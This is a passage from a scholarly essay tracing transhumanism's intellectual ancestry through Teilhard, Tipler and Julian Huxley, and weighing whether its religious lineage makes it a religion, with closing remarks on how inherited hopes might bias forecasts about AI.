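Steinhart created some of the likeness between Teilhard and modern transhumanism himself, as he openly explains. He replaces Teilhard's "consciousness" with "computation" and sorts Teilhard's stages of evolution into the six that Ray Kurzweil published in 2005. Both changes make Teilhard sound more like Kurzweil. Steinhart also wants transhumanists to find allies among liberal Christians, which would be easier if the two groups shared an ancestor.

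The best evidence of influence comes from Frank Tipler, who took the name for his infinitely powerful computer at the end of time, the Omega Point, from Teilhard. Tipler and John Barrow set out the theory in 1986. It requires the universe to stop expanding and collapse, because the collapse would supply the energy for computation. They compared the soul to a computer program that the body runs, and said this view had much in common with those of Aristotle and Aquinas. If the soul is a program, simulating the dead would bring them back, which Tipler later called resurrection. But the expansion of the universe is speeding up, so a collapse is unlikely. Steinhart also finds Tipler's philosophical argument very weak, since Tipler defended the principle that intelligence will never die out partly by calling the principle beautiful.

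According to Steinhart, the roboticist Hans Moravec took up some of Barrow and Tipler's ideas. The case for linking Kurzweil to Teilhard is weaker. Kurzweil wrote that evolution "moves inexorably toward our conception of God, albeit never reaching this ideal", and he expects intelligence to spread until the universe wakes up. But his theory doesn't require the universe to collapse, and it has no final point and no Christ. Steinhart supports the link mainly by comparing similar passages. He says that many transhumanists work within Teilhard's scheme without knowing where it came from. This is possible, but a historian would still need to show which intermediaries Kurzweil used.

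The movement also had a more direct link to Teilhard. Ettinger, one of its founding figures, quoted him in *Man into Superman* (1972), sixteen years before the first issue of *Extropy*. But Ettinger also drew on a surgeon and a molecular biologist in the same book, and he had already made his case for freezing the dead in 1964. The quotations show that he found Teilhard useful, but they don't show that he got his hope of immortality from him.

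### Huxley's word

Julian Huxley (1887–1975) was a founder of modern evolutionary biology and the first director-general of UNESCO. The word "transhumanism" isn't in the 1927 edition of his *Religion without Revelation*, although many writers, including Nick Bostrom, have said that he coined it there. Dard and Moatti (2016), in *Aux origines du mot transhumanisme*, trace the mistake to a revised edition of 1957.

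Dunér found the actual coinage of "transhumanism" in Huxley's private papers. On 11 February 1951, Huxley noted that a doctor in T. S. Eliot's play *The Cocktail Party* uses the word "transhuman", and wrote, "Why not Transhumanism for the religion of the future?" He had slightly misremembered the play, in which another character, speaking to the doctor, uses "transhumanised" for people who pass through suffering to illumination. Huxley liked "trans-" because it suggested transformation, whereas his earlier name for his outlook, "evolutionary humanism", seemed to him to draw attention to the biological past. He introduced the word in a public lecture in Washington in April 1951, and a 1957 essay made it better known.

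Others had used similar words before Julian Huxley. Dante's verb *trasumanar* dates from the early fourteenth century. In 1940 the Canadian writer W. D. Lighthall wrote about transhumanism in St Paul. The French engineer Jean Coutrot used *transhumanisme* in a talk on 28 May 1939. Dunér dates his use of the word to 1937, but the earliest example Dard and Moatti give is a commentator's reference to his "transhumanist" schemes on 15 May 1939. Dunér also says Coutrot was not thinking about the evolution of human nature, whereas Dard and Moatti find several meanings in his 28 May talk, including the idea that humans have changed before and will change again. The word may have reached Julian through his brother, the novelist Aldous Huxley, who was a friend of Coutrot, but nobody has shown that it did, or that Julian had read Lighthall.

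Eliot and Dante used the word for a religious experience, but Huxley could have borrowed it without sharing their beliefs. He wanted it because he thought every society needed a system of beliefs about human destiny, and Christianity could no longer supply one. For him a religion was whatever related people to their destiny, with or without gods. Whether that makes transhumanism a religion depends on the definition, but Huxley was deliberately designing a replacement for Christianity, and he had been working on the idea since the 1910s.

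### Huxley and Teilhard

Andrew Pilsch, a scholar of English who published a book on transhumanism in 2017, thinks Huxley got the idea from Teilhard. He argues that their collaboration led directly to Huxley's essay on transhumanism, which he calls "very Teilhardian". The dates seem to support him. The two men met in Paris in 1946 and became friends, and Huxley began using the word "noosphere". On 1 January 1951, six weeks before Huxley's private note, Teilhard wrote to a friend that he had "strongly influenced" Huxley.

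Dunér replies that Huxley had held the main ideas for decades. In 1917 Huxley drew a graph on which evolution speeds up at a critical point, when mental abilities become more useful for survival than bodily ones. By the 1920s he was describing humankind as the conscious part of evolution. Teilhard, a priest, was reading the atheist Huxley before they met. In 1941 he told a friend that Huxley's essays were close to his own thinking, except that God was missing. He also took from Huxley the idea that humans were "evolution conscious of itself", and credited him.

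Huxley borrowed some of Teilhard's vocabulary, and Dunér allows that "transhuman" may have been part of it. But in his 1951 lecture Huxley called God an "erroneous hypothesis", and the next year he turned down an article by Teilhard because it wasn't scientific enough. In his 1959 foreword to the English edition of *The Phenomenon of Man*, he praised the book but found it "impossible to follow" Teilhard's attempt to reconcile evolution with the supernatural parts of Christianity. Pilsch relies mainly on this foreword and the 1957 essay, neither of which can show what Huxley believed before 1946. Dunér draws on earlier papers, which make it much more likely that Teilhard encouraged Huxley than that he gave him the idea.

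### Darwin, and a disputed founder

Dunér concludes more broadly that transhumanism grew out of evolutionary thinking after Darwin and is not simply an heir of the Renaissance or the Enlightenment. Pico did not expect humans to rise by mastering nature. Enlightenment philosophers wanted to reorganize society, but they could not yet see humanity as an unfinished biological species. Darwin made that view possible, and experimental biology then suggested that people might complete their own evolution. Huxley believed that natural selection had no purpose and had reached a dead end. The world wars had also left him afraid that human nature was not good enough for modern society. He concluded that people had to give evolution a purpose and take control of it.

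Dunér's account explains the ambition to improve the species better than an appeal to Bacon or Condorcet does. It is less convincing about long life, since Condorcet imagined lives without a fixed limit before Darwin was born, and the wish for cryonic preservation does not depend on the theory of evolution. Her account also leaves more room for religion than it first appears to. She thinks Julian Huxley was looking for meaning in a universe that his grandfather, T. H. Huxley, had found meaningless. She sees some eschatology in his concern with humanity's ultimate destiny, though he expected progress to have no end.

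Leading transhumanists deny that Huxley founded their movement. Max More says that Huxley never developed his view into a philosophical position. Natasha Vita-More, who wrote a "Transhumanist Manifesto" in 1983, calls the supposed connection a "misunderstanding". The historian Elise Bohan calls it an "error", but Dunér points out that Bohan based this on what More and Vita-More had said.

The printed evidence is against a complete break. In 1965 the American writer D. S. Halacy took up "transhuman" from Huxley in a book about cyborgs. The futurist FM-2030, who helped to popularize the word, put Halacy's book on the reading lists for his courses. More's 1990 list included a book by the science journalist Albert Rosenfeld that mentions "Sir Julian Huxley's 'trans-humans'". In 1991 *Extropy* printed a glossary that credited Huxley with "transhuman" and More with "transhumanism". Huxley had coined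 "transhumanism" but not "transhuman". Two years later a new glossary left him out. More may still have coined "transhumanism" independently, as he says he did, since the 1991 glossary mentions Huxley only for "transhuman". Dunér accepts this possibility. She also doesn't call Huxley the sole founder, and thinks that the broader trends might have gone the same way without him.

She suggests that the new transhumanists ignored Huxley partly because they wanted to look new. His support for eugenics also gave them good reason to avoid him. He joined the Eugenics Society in 1925 and was its president from 1959 to 1962, and all his life he wanted to discourage people he considered genetically inferior from having children. In 1936 he predicted that eugenics would be part of "the religion of the future", and fifteen years later he proposed transhumanism as that religion, using the same phrase.

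## Whether religious ancestry makes a movement religious

Huxley wanted transhumanism to be a religion. Most later transhumanists have wanted nothing of the kind, but critics often reply that it is one anyway, because of where its ideas came from. Written out, the argument is short:

1. Transhumanism descends from religion.
2. Whatever descends from religion is religious.
3. So transhumanism is religious.

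Historical research can support the first premise, but the conclusion also needs the second, which is false as it stands. Many European hospitals began as religious houses. Nuns still run some, while others now belong to city councils and employ people of any faith or none. To find out which are religious, one has to look at what goes on there today. A defender could amend the premise to say that whatever descends from religion and keeps its religious features is religious. That is true, but it makes descent irrelevant to the argument, because anything with those features would be religious wherever it came from.

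A better defence is that people who take over an idea, unlike those who take over a hospital, may adopt its religious content without noticing. This is the secularization thesis, the claim that a modern idea is a religious idea with God removed. Philosophers have debated it mostly in connection with the idea of progress.

### Löwith and Blumenberg on progress

Karl Löwith, a German philosopher in American exile, made the classic case in a 1949 congress paper, *The Theological Implications of the Philosophy of History*. He starts from the premise that events do not show any overall meaning by themselves, so anyone who says that history as a whole is going somewhere has to assume a future goal. The Greeks did not assume one. They thought states grew and decayed like living things, and the historian Polybius, who described Rome's rise to world power, expected Rome to fall too. The Hebrew prophets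 and then the Christians taught people to see a single history moving towards a final fulfilment.

According to Löwith, modern thinkers still believed that history had a direction but changed their account of what moved it. In 1681 the French bishop Bossuet published a universal history that ran from the creation to Charlemagne and presented God as directing events. Voltaire's history of 1756 continued from Charlemagne, with human will and reason in God's place. Löwith concluded that people who hope for a better world are "still Jews and Christians", regardless of how they see themselves.

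Löwith's view supports the second premise less clearly than this suggests. In *Meaning in History*, he described modern accounts of history as "Christian in derivation and anti-Christian in result". He thought their ancestry made them confused, because they promise a final meaning without the faith that once supplied it.

Hans Blumenberg's *The Legitimacy of the Modern Age* (1983; German original 1966) denied that the idea of progress descends from Christian teaching about the end of the world. In that teaching, the end breaks into history from outside, whereas people who believe in progress project forward what is already happening. The feelings don't match well either. The first Christians longed for their Lord to return, but the Church was soon praying for the end to be postponed, and by the time the idea of progress appeared, Christians mostly dreaded the Last Judgment.

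Blumenberg proposed another origin for the idea of progress, one that didn't require a theory of all history. Astronomers could see that their science grew more accurate as observations accumulated over long periods. Seventeenth-century natural philosophers began to treat research as shared work that would outlast any of them, and writers argued over whether they could equal the ancients.

Blumenberg argued that many later thinkers claimed all history was progress because Christianity had taught people to expect an account of history from beginning to end. When people stopped believing in Creation and Judgment, they still felt they owed such an account, and they used progress to supply it, although the idea was too limited to provide one. He called this "reoccupation", meaning that a new idea takes the place of an old one without having grown out of it.

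Löwith replied to Blumenberg in a 1968 review that to secularize something *means* to make it worldly, so it is no objection that progress is worldly and the Last Judgment isn't. Torbidoni (2020) quotes and defends this reply in *Secularization, a valid category?*, and adds that reoccupation and Löwith's "transposition" are less different than Blumenberg thought. Löwith's reply is fair, but it makes his thesis very easy to satisfy. If the cause and content of the expected event can change, along with the feelings it arouses, not much is left to identify as Christian except an interest in the future.

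### Three tests for the singularity

Blumenberg proposed a stricter standard, based on the old legal meaning of "secularization," the seizure of church property. Someone complaining of a seizure would have to identify the property and show that the Church had owned it and that somebody else had taken it without the Church's agreement. Blumenberg wanted the same proof from anyone who claimed that an idea had been secularized. He did not discuss the singularity, but it makes a good test case.

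Whether the singularity shares its content with Christian teaching depends on whose version it is. Frank Tipler's plainly does, since he expects the resurrection of everyone who has ever lived and calls the end point God. I. J. Good's machine that designs better machines has no counterpart in Christian teaching. Ray Kurzweil falls in between. He expects an end to ageing and death, but he predicts this by extending trends in computing, which is how Blumenberg thought believers in progress reasoned. But the progress Blumenberg defended had no final goal, and he valued it partly for that reason, since people who think they know history's goal may treat everyone else as a means to it. Kurzweil's singularity has a date on which everything changes, which makes it closer to the Last Judgment than to progress without a final goal.

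The second test is original ownership, or whether the idea belonged to Christianity first. Blumenberg admitted that hardly anything in Christianity is wholly original, and suggested looking for ideas highly specific to it. The wish to escape death fails this test because it already appears in Gilgamesh, while the resurrection of all the dead does much better.

Acceleration is harder to judge. Ernst Benz found it in Christian accounts of salvation, but Blumenberg distinguished shortening the time that remains from doing more within it. In 1532 Martin Luther objected when his colleague Melanchthon predicted that the world would last another four hundred years, because Luther believed God would cut the remaining time short. Kurzweil instead expects more to happen in each year. Blumenberg traced the modern wish for speed to the length of a human life, since research takes generations and people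 would like to see the results. His explanation also fits Pattie Maes's observation about her colleagues' forecasts of immortality.

The third test, removal without consent, is hard to satisfy here, because Teilhard was a priest who brought his own theology to evolution, and Tipler thinks he is uniting theology with physics. Löwith complained that talk of legitimacy suits only "verifiable property relations", and he seems to be right in this case. The test matters for Blumenberg's defence of the modern age against a charge of theft, but it has little to do with ancestry, because a borrowed idea has the same origin whether or not the lender agreed.

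So Tipler's version is close to a proven case of secularization, and Good's is not. Reoccupation describes Kurzweil better. His six stages, from atoms to a universe that wakes up, are an account of all history, which trends in computer chips can't support. Max More's continual improvement with no end state is much nearer to the modest progress that Blumenberg thought legitimate. But even when a new answer takes over a question that religion used to answer, that doesn't make the new answer religious. Darwin's theory of evolution explains where species came from, as the Book of Genesis did, but it is not a religious doctrine.

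### Which definition of religion

If ancestry doesn't decide whether transhumanism is a religion, the answer depends on how religion is defined. Substantive definitions identify a religion by its content, usually belief in gods or other supernatural beings, while functional definitions identify it by what it does for people, such as giving their lives meaning.

Hava Tirosh-Samuelson, a scholar of Judaism at Arizona State University, is a critic of transhumanism. In *Transhumanism as a Secularist Faith* (2012), she argues that transhumanists have turned religious hopes into engineering goals and so credited technology with the power to save. She concludes that, by all measures, transhumanism "functions as a religion, albeit a secularized one".

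"By all measures" is too strong. Tirosh-Samuelson lists features that scholars commonly find in world religions: supernatural beings, a line between sacred and profane, rituals, a moral code, religious feelings, prayer, and a worldview with a way of life and a group to promote it. Transhumanists have a worldview and a group, and arguably a moral code. Most of them don't believe in gods or pray, and she says only that the movement will eventually develop rituals. She calls the part of it concerned with present-day enhancement "straightforwardly secular" and finds most of the religious themes among those who hope to live on in computers. On a substantive definition, then, most transhumanists don't belong to a religion by virtue of being transhumanists, and Mormon transhumanists are religious because they are Mormons.

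Transhumanism's function is a stronger reason to call it religious than its ancestry. Gregory Jordan, a transhumanist whom Tirosh-Samuelson discusses, wrote in 2006 that the movement gives people purpose and something greater than their present condition, and that it has its own art, vocabulary and songs. The sociologist Amarnath Amarasingam classed futurology as a new religious movement because it has charismatic leaders, authoritative texts and a fairly complete vision of salvation. Jordan thinks transhumanism resembles older religions because all people share certain desires, so one can call it a religion and still doubt that it descends from one.

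A definition of religion broad enough to include transhumanism also admits other movements and pastimes. Communism had leaders, texts and a promised future, and Tirosh-Samuelson herself compares Huxley's programme with it. Nationalists have songs and martyrs. Serious football supporters meet every week and sing together, which gives them more ritual than most transhumanists have. Some scholars call all of these religions. But in that case, calling transhumanism a religion means only that it matters a great deal to some of its adherents. Others, such as those who just take a few life-extension supplements, don't organize their lives around the singularity.

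Critics sometimes show that transhumanism functions like a religion, and then speak as if they had also shown that its adherents believe in the supernatural or ignore evidence. But a movement can function like a religion without its adherents doing either.

In later work Tirosh-Samuelson went further, calling transhumanism "techno-idolatry", the worship of human products in place of God. Sherbert (2025), in *Transhumanism, Religion, and Techno-Idolatry*, objects that she confuses an idol with a fetish. Worshippers take an idol for the god itself, while a fetish, in the philosopher Jacques Derrida's sense, stands in for something absent without fully replacing it. Sherbert's Jewish examples are the shofar, the ram's horn blown in synagogue, and tefillin, small boxes of scripture worn in prayer. Both connect people with God without being thought to contain him. Sherbert thinks brain implants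 and AI can work similarly for transhumanists, as additions that remain open to new uses and meanings. He also points out that many transhumanists mean their talk of becoming gods metaphorically, and that Tirosh-Samuelson treats the movement as unified despite admitting how varied it is.

His point about metaphor is good, but it doesn't cover Tipler, who means God literally. The comparison with the shofar is less convincing, because a shofar is a sign of God to people who already believe in him, and it isn't clear what an atheist's brain implant would be a sign of. Both scholars are describing an attitude to technology in religious terms, and only someone who believes in a true God can fully make the charge of idolatry.

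Krüger has more recently rejected the choice between secular and religious. He points out that secular transhumanists and traditional theologians both have reasons to keep the secular and the religious apart, since the transhumanists want to look scientific and the theologians want to present the movement as a counterfeit of real religion. One theologian he discusses, Oliver Dürr, finds "pseudo-transcendence" and "pseudo-eschatology" throughout it. Krüger borrows the idea of "multiple temporalities" from the historian Helge Jordheim and the scholar of religion Lorenz Trein. They describe several ways of understanding history that exist at the same time and react to each other, rather than a religious age followed by a secular one. For at least two centuries, some people have seen progress as human work, some have set their hopes on God alone, and others have held that God's plan unfolds through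 human progress. There are transhumanists in the first and third groups.

This describes the quarrel better than either side does and explains why it never ends. It is less useful for finding out whether a particular transhumanist believes in God or whether a particular prediction is likely to come true, though those questions still have answers.

### Ancestry and truth

The genetic fallacy is rejecting a belief merely because of where it came from. The chemist August Kekulé said he thought of the ring structure of benzene while daydreaming about a snake biting its own tail. Daydreams are a poor source of chemistry, but chemists tested the idea and found that benzene is a ring.

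Forecasts about AI should get the same treatment. Good's argument requires machines that can do AI research better than people. One could test this by giving a model and a group of human experts the same research problems. If the model did better, that would support this step of his argument, though it wouldn't show that each round of improvement leads to a bigger one. The strength of that evidence wouldn't depend on whether Good had grown up reading the Book of Revelation.

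A more careful argument from origins is what philosophers call a debunking argument. Its premise is that people would have come to hold a belief whether or not it was true, so the fact that they hold it is no evidence for it, though the belief may still be true. If engineers expect a singularity only because their culture taught them to expect an end of the world, their confidence gives other people little reason to expect one.

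Critics make the best use of the lineage when they ask whether inherited hopes and fears bias forecasts about AI. Much of what the public hears about future AI is expert opinion, and experts must decide which of many uncertain forecasts to take seriously. Someone who hopes never to die may too readily believe a projection that ends in immortality, and a familiar story of doom may seem more plausible than it should. The record of past forecasts gives some grounds for suspicion. Bostrom noted in 2014 that people had been predicting human-level AI since the 1940s, usually placing it about twenty years away.

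But twenty years is also a convenient forecast for someone with no religious background, because it is near enough to interest people and far enough away that a mistake won't soon be embarrassing. To show that religion causes the bias, one would have to compare forecasters with different upbringings who had seen the same evidence. The bias could also run the other way, since a person who dislikes religion may dismiss a valid warning because it resembles a sermon. And a debunking argument only reduces the weight of people's opinions, not of test results.

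### The lineage in use

The historian Nils Gilman (2026), in *Immanentizing the Eschaton, Nerd Edition*, shows how easily these questions can be confused. He wrote it in the September week when Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic, warning that the industry was gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, a senior Anthropic researcher, publicly backed Coxon and put the chance of human extinction this decade above ten per cent. Gilman compares such talk with the Marxist and fascist movements that the philosopher Eric Voegelin accused, in the mid-twentieth century, of trying to "immanentize the eschaton", or bring about the last judgement inside history by their own efforts. Gilman thinks AI executives cast themselves as prophets in the same way, whether they promise abundance or predict extinction.

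He may be right about the executives, but that wouldn't show whether ten per cent is too high. He makes a better objection in passing, when he agrees with another writer that Hubinger's number seems to have come from nowhere. That objection is about evidence, and Hubinger could answer it by showing how he reached the figure.

Gilman was introducing a conversation with Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, who also sees some truth in the joke about "the rapture of the nerds". Kelly finds it silly to expect either heaven on earth or the death of everyone, with nothing in between. He expects slow, uneven improvement and says that paradise would bore him. He also argues that people recognize a singularity only afterwards. Language was one, he says, and nobody could have known it at the time. On an exponential curve, every point looks like the moment before take-off. This is a sound warning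 against using such a curve to predict when a singularity will happen, and it does not depend on theology, although Kelly is a Christian who had a conversion experience in Jerusalem one Easter morning.

The science writer Adam Becker is more hostile. In *More Everything Forever* he criticizes the hope of living forever in space with unlimited energy, and Farrell recommends the book as a guide to how AI works "as myth". According to Farrell, Becker's main objection is that people who hold this hope ignore physical limits, and that accepting those limits would make the available political choices easier to see. If the physics is right, the objection would also apply to a vision with no religious ancestry.

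Scholars can study the religious language without taking a side. Beth Singler, an anthropologist at the University of Zurich, has collected tweets by people who said they were "blessed by the algorithm", often because a platform had shown their work to a larger audience. She can ask what these people mean by the phrase, and how seriously they mean it, without deciding whether AI will ever deserve religious language.

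Some transhumanists welcome the connection with religion. Mormons commonly believe that people can progress towards godhood, and many believe that God progresses too, so Lincoln Cannon has called Mormonism the most transhumanist religion. James Hughes, a sociologist and a leading transhumanist, wants an alliance with believers because he thinks safe enhancement for everyone will need broad support. The sociologist William Sims Bainbridge also accepts the likeness, but he thinks technological immortality will make most religions obsolete and that they will try to suppress it. His prediction fits poorly with the Mormon Transhumanist Association, which Tirosh-Samuelson notes was the first religious group to affiliate with the World Transhumanist Association.
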